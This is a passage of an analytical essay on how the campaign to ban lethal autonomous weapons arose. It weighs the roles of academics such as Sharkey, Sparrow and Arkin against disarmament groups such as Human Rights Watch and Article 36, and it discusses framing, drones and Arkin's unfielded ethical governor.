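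The dates do not entirely fit this theory. According to Altmann and colleagues, Human Rights Watch had already approached ICRAC in February 2012, so Article 36's announcement cannot have started Human Rights Watch's interest, though it may have sped up its work. Campaigners also already had other work, with campaigns against nuclear weapons and the use of explosives in towns under way. The theory explains why the robot campaign resembled the landmine campaign better than it explains why its organisers chose robots over, say, depleted uranium.

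Carpenter's theory explains well why so many groups joined once Human Rights Watch had taken the lead, but it doesn't explain why Human Rights Watch changed its mind. On either account, the involvement of experienced campaigners best explains what changed between 2009 and 2013. The law, the forum and the academics' main arguments already existed in 2009, but disarmament organisations were still treating the subject as science fiction.

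The old method did not fully suit robots. Laura Boillot of Article 36 told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen that campaigners could not show the victims' perspective as they had with landmines, because nobody had used the weapons. By November 2018, 28 countries had called for a ban, but 26 of them were associated with the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries. Many of these countries worried less about the laws of war than about falling further behind richer countries militarily.

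### Soldiers, drones and a memorable name

The US military paid for research on robot ethics and expected to buy the robots. It could also set rules for every American weapon in a single directive, whereas care robots have thousands of separate buyers. This helps explain why the Pentagon acted early.

The armed forces' interest in autonomous weapons does not explain the critics' success. Sharkey, one of those critics, studied military robots on a fellowship from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, and had learned to deal with the press on an earlier fellowship in public engagement. The armed forces' interest also worked against a treaty, since the governments most likely to buy autonomous weapons had the most to lose from a ban.

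Drone strikes made officials more willing to listen. Alston's work on drones led him to robots, and Sharkey was one of the first speakers at a new British parliamentary group on drones. One of its vice-chairs later counted four debates on drones and related matters in a year. But anger about drones doesn't seem to have driven the campaign, since it targeted a weapon that did not exist instead of drones, which were already killing people. Carpenter asks why in World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*. One likely reason is that a campaign against drones would have meant asking the United States and its allies to give up something they were using.

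In "Losing Humanity", Human Rights Watch deliberately treated robots separately from drones. On the day it was published, Carpenter wrote on Duck of Minerva that earlier critics had confused the two, and had argued variously about civilians, easier wars and a right not to be killed by a machine. The report focused on protecting civilians, which she thought was the argument most likely to persuade lawyers and armed forces. A reader objected that this was a weak foundation because the campaign would get stuck in debates about the limits of AI. He was largely right about the debates, but the argument about civilians did help to get governments talking.

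The name "killer robots" probably mattered less than people on either side assumed. Kevin Young and Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and described the results in an article for Good Authority. People were no more opposed to the weapons when the question called them "killer robots". Opposition also didn't rise overall when the survey first asked people which science fiction films they had seen. Only heavy viewers of science fiction reacted more strongly to that reminder.

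Carpenter found that the name "killer robots" seemed to affect press coverage. That was useful to a campaign with no victims to show, but a few years earlier the association with science fiction had led disarmament groups to dismiss the subject. "Robot nanny" is also a vivid phrase, but it did not lead to treaty talks.

Having roboticists among the critics made the campaign more credible by helping to answer the charge that its concerns were science fiction. In a letter that the University of Sheffield quotes, the head of Human Rights Watch's arms division called Sharkey the campaign's "preeminent technical expert" and one of its best spokespersons. But expertise alone doesn't explain the influence on policy, since Sharkey was also a roboticist when he wrote about robot nannies, and Arkin, who opposed a ban, was a roboticist too. People other than these experts also largely decided what the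 campaign would ask for. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen argue that campaigners preferred a ban partly because regulation would have drawn them into technical debates in which ICRAC's members knew more than they did.

### The governor that no army is known to use

No armed force is publicly known to have fielded Arkin's ethical governor or any software descended from it. Some weapons have limits on where they may go or what they may attack, and American planners use software to estimate civilian deaths, but these do not come from Arkin's design. DARPA's ASIMOV programme develops tests for autonomous weapons, not a governor to put in them. Armies keep much of their software secret, so such software could exist, but a government with a working governor would have had good reason to mention it in Geneva as evidence against a ban.

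Arkin had the harder task because his software needed a robot that could recognise civilians and an army willing to buy it, while Sparrow's argument could influence a United Nations report as soon as the report's writer had read it. Critics such as Sparrow and Asaro have had more influence on what policymakers discuss than on which weapons armies use, and no army is known to have given up a weapon because of what either of them wrote.

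Arkin's hypothesis that autonomous weapons could obey the laws of war better than humans do has also outlasted his prototype. Kellenberger raised a version of it in 2011. At a Red Cross conference in October 2024, a moderator mentioned that some people expected this and asked a panelist, Conroy (2024), how plausible it was. The idea gives governments a respectable reason to resist a ban, even though nobody has built a robot that confirms it.

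### Machine ethics or advocacy?

The best argument for crediting the academics is that the campaigners depended on their ideas. Landmine campaigners could use photographs and casualty figures, but campaigners against lethal robots had no victims to point to, so they had to persuade people with arguments about what would happen. They took most of these arguments from Sharkey, Sparrow, Matthias and Asaro. According to ICRAC's founders, Moyes and Human Rights Watch both sought out the group. Diplomats in Geneva are still discussing who would be responsible for a robot's actions.

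The case for crediting the advocates rests mostly on timing. Academics had been raising concerns since 2004, but in the spring of 2011 no campaigning organisation had the subject formally on its agenda. The CCW's members agreed to discuss it a year after "Losing Humanity" was published. In *Reversing the Gun Sights Revisited* (Duck of Minerva, 2015), Carpenter credits a "savvy and well-organized network" of disarmament groups with getting the subject onto the UN agenda. These groups also decided which academic arguments to use. They left out most of ICRAC's original programme and promoted "meaningful human control" themselves.

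Accounts differ on how much the academics did to found the campaign. Wareham recalled in 2017 that Human Rights Watch and its usual partners had agreed to campaign before they invited Sharkey to join. But ICRAC's founders wrote in 2013 that they were at the New York meeting in October 2012 where the groups decided to form a coalition. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaigner's Kit* (2019) lists ICRAC as a co-founder. The written accounts are probably more reliable, since one dates from within a year of the meeting and the other is the campaign's own.

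The answer also depends on what counts as machine ethics. If the term covers only attempts to build moral machines, such as Arkin's, the field mainly contributed the proposal that campaigners opposed. If it includes critics such as Sparrow, Sharkey and Asaro, it also supplied many of the questions that governments are still discussing. Disarmament groups, however, probably deserve more credit for getting governments to discuss them.
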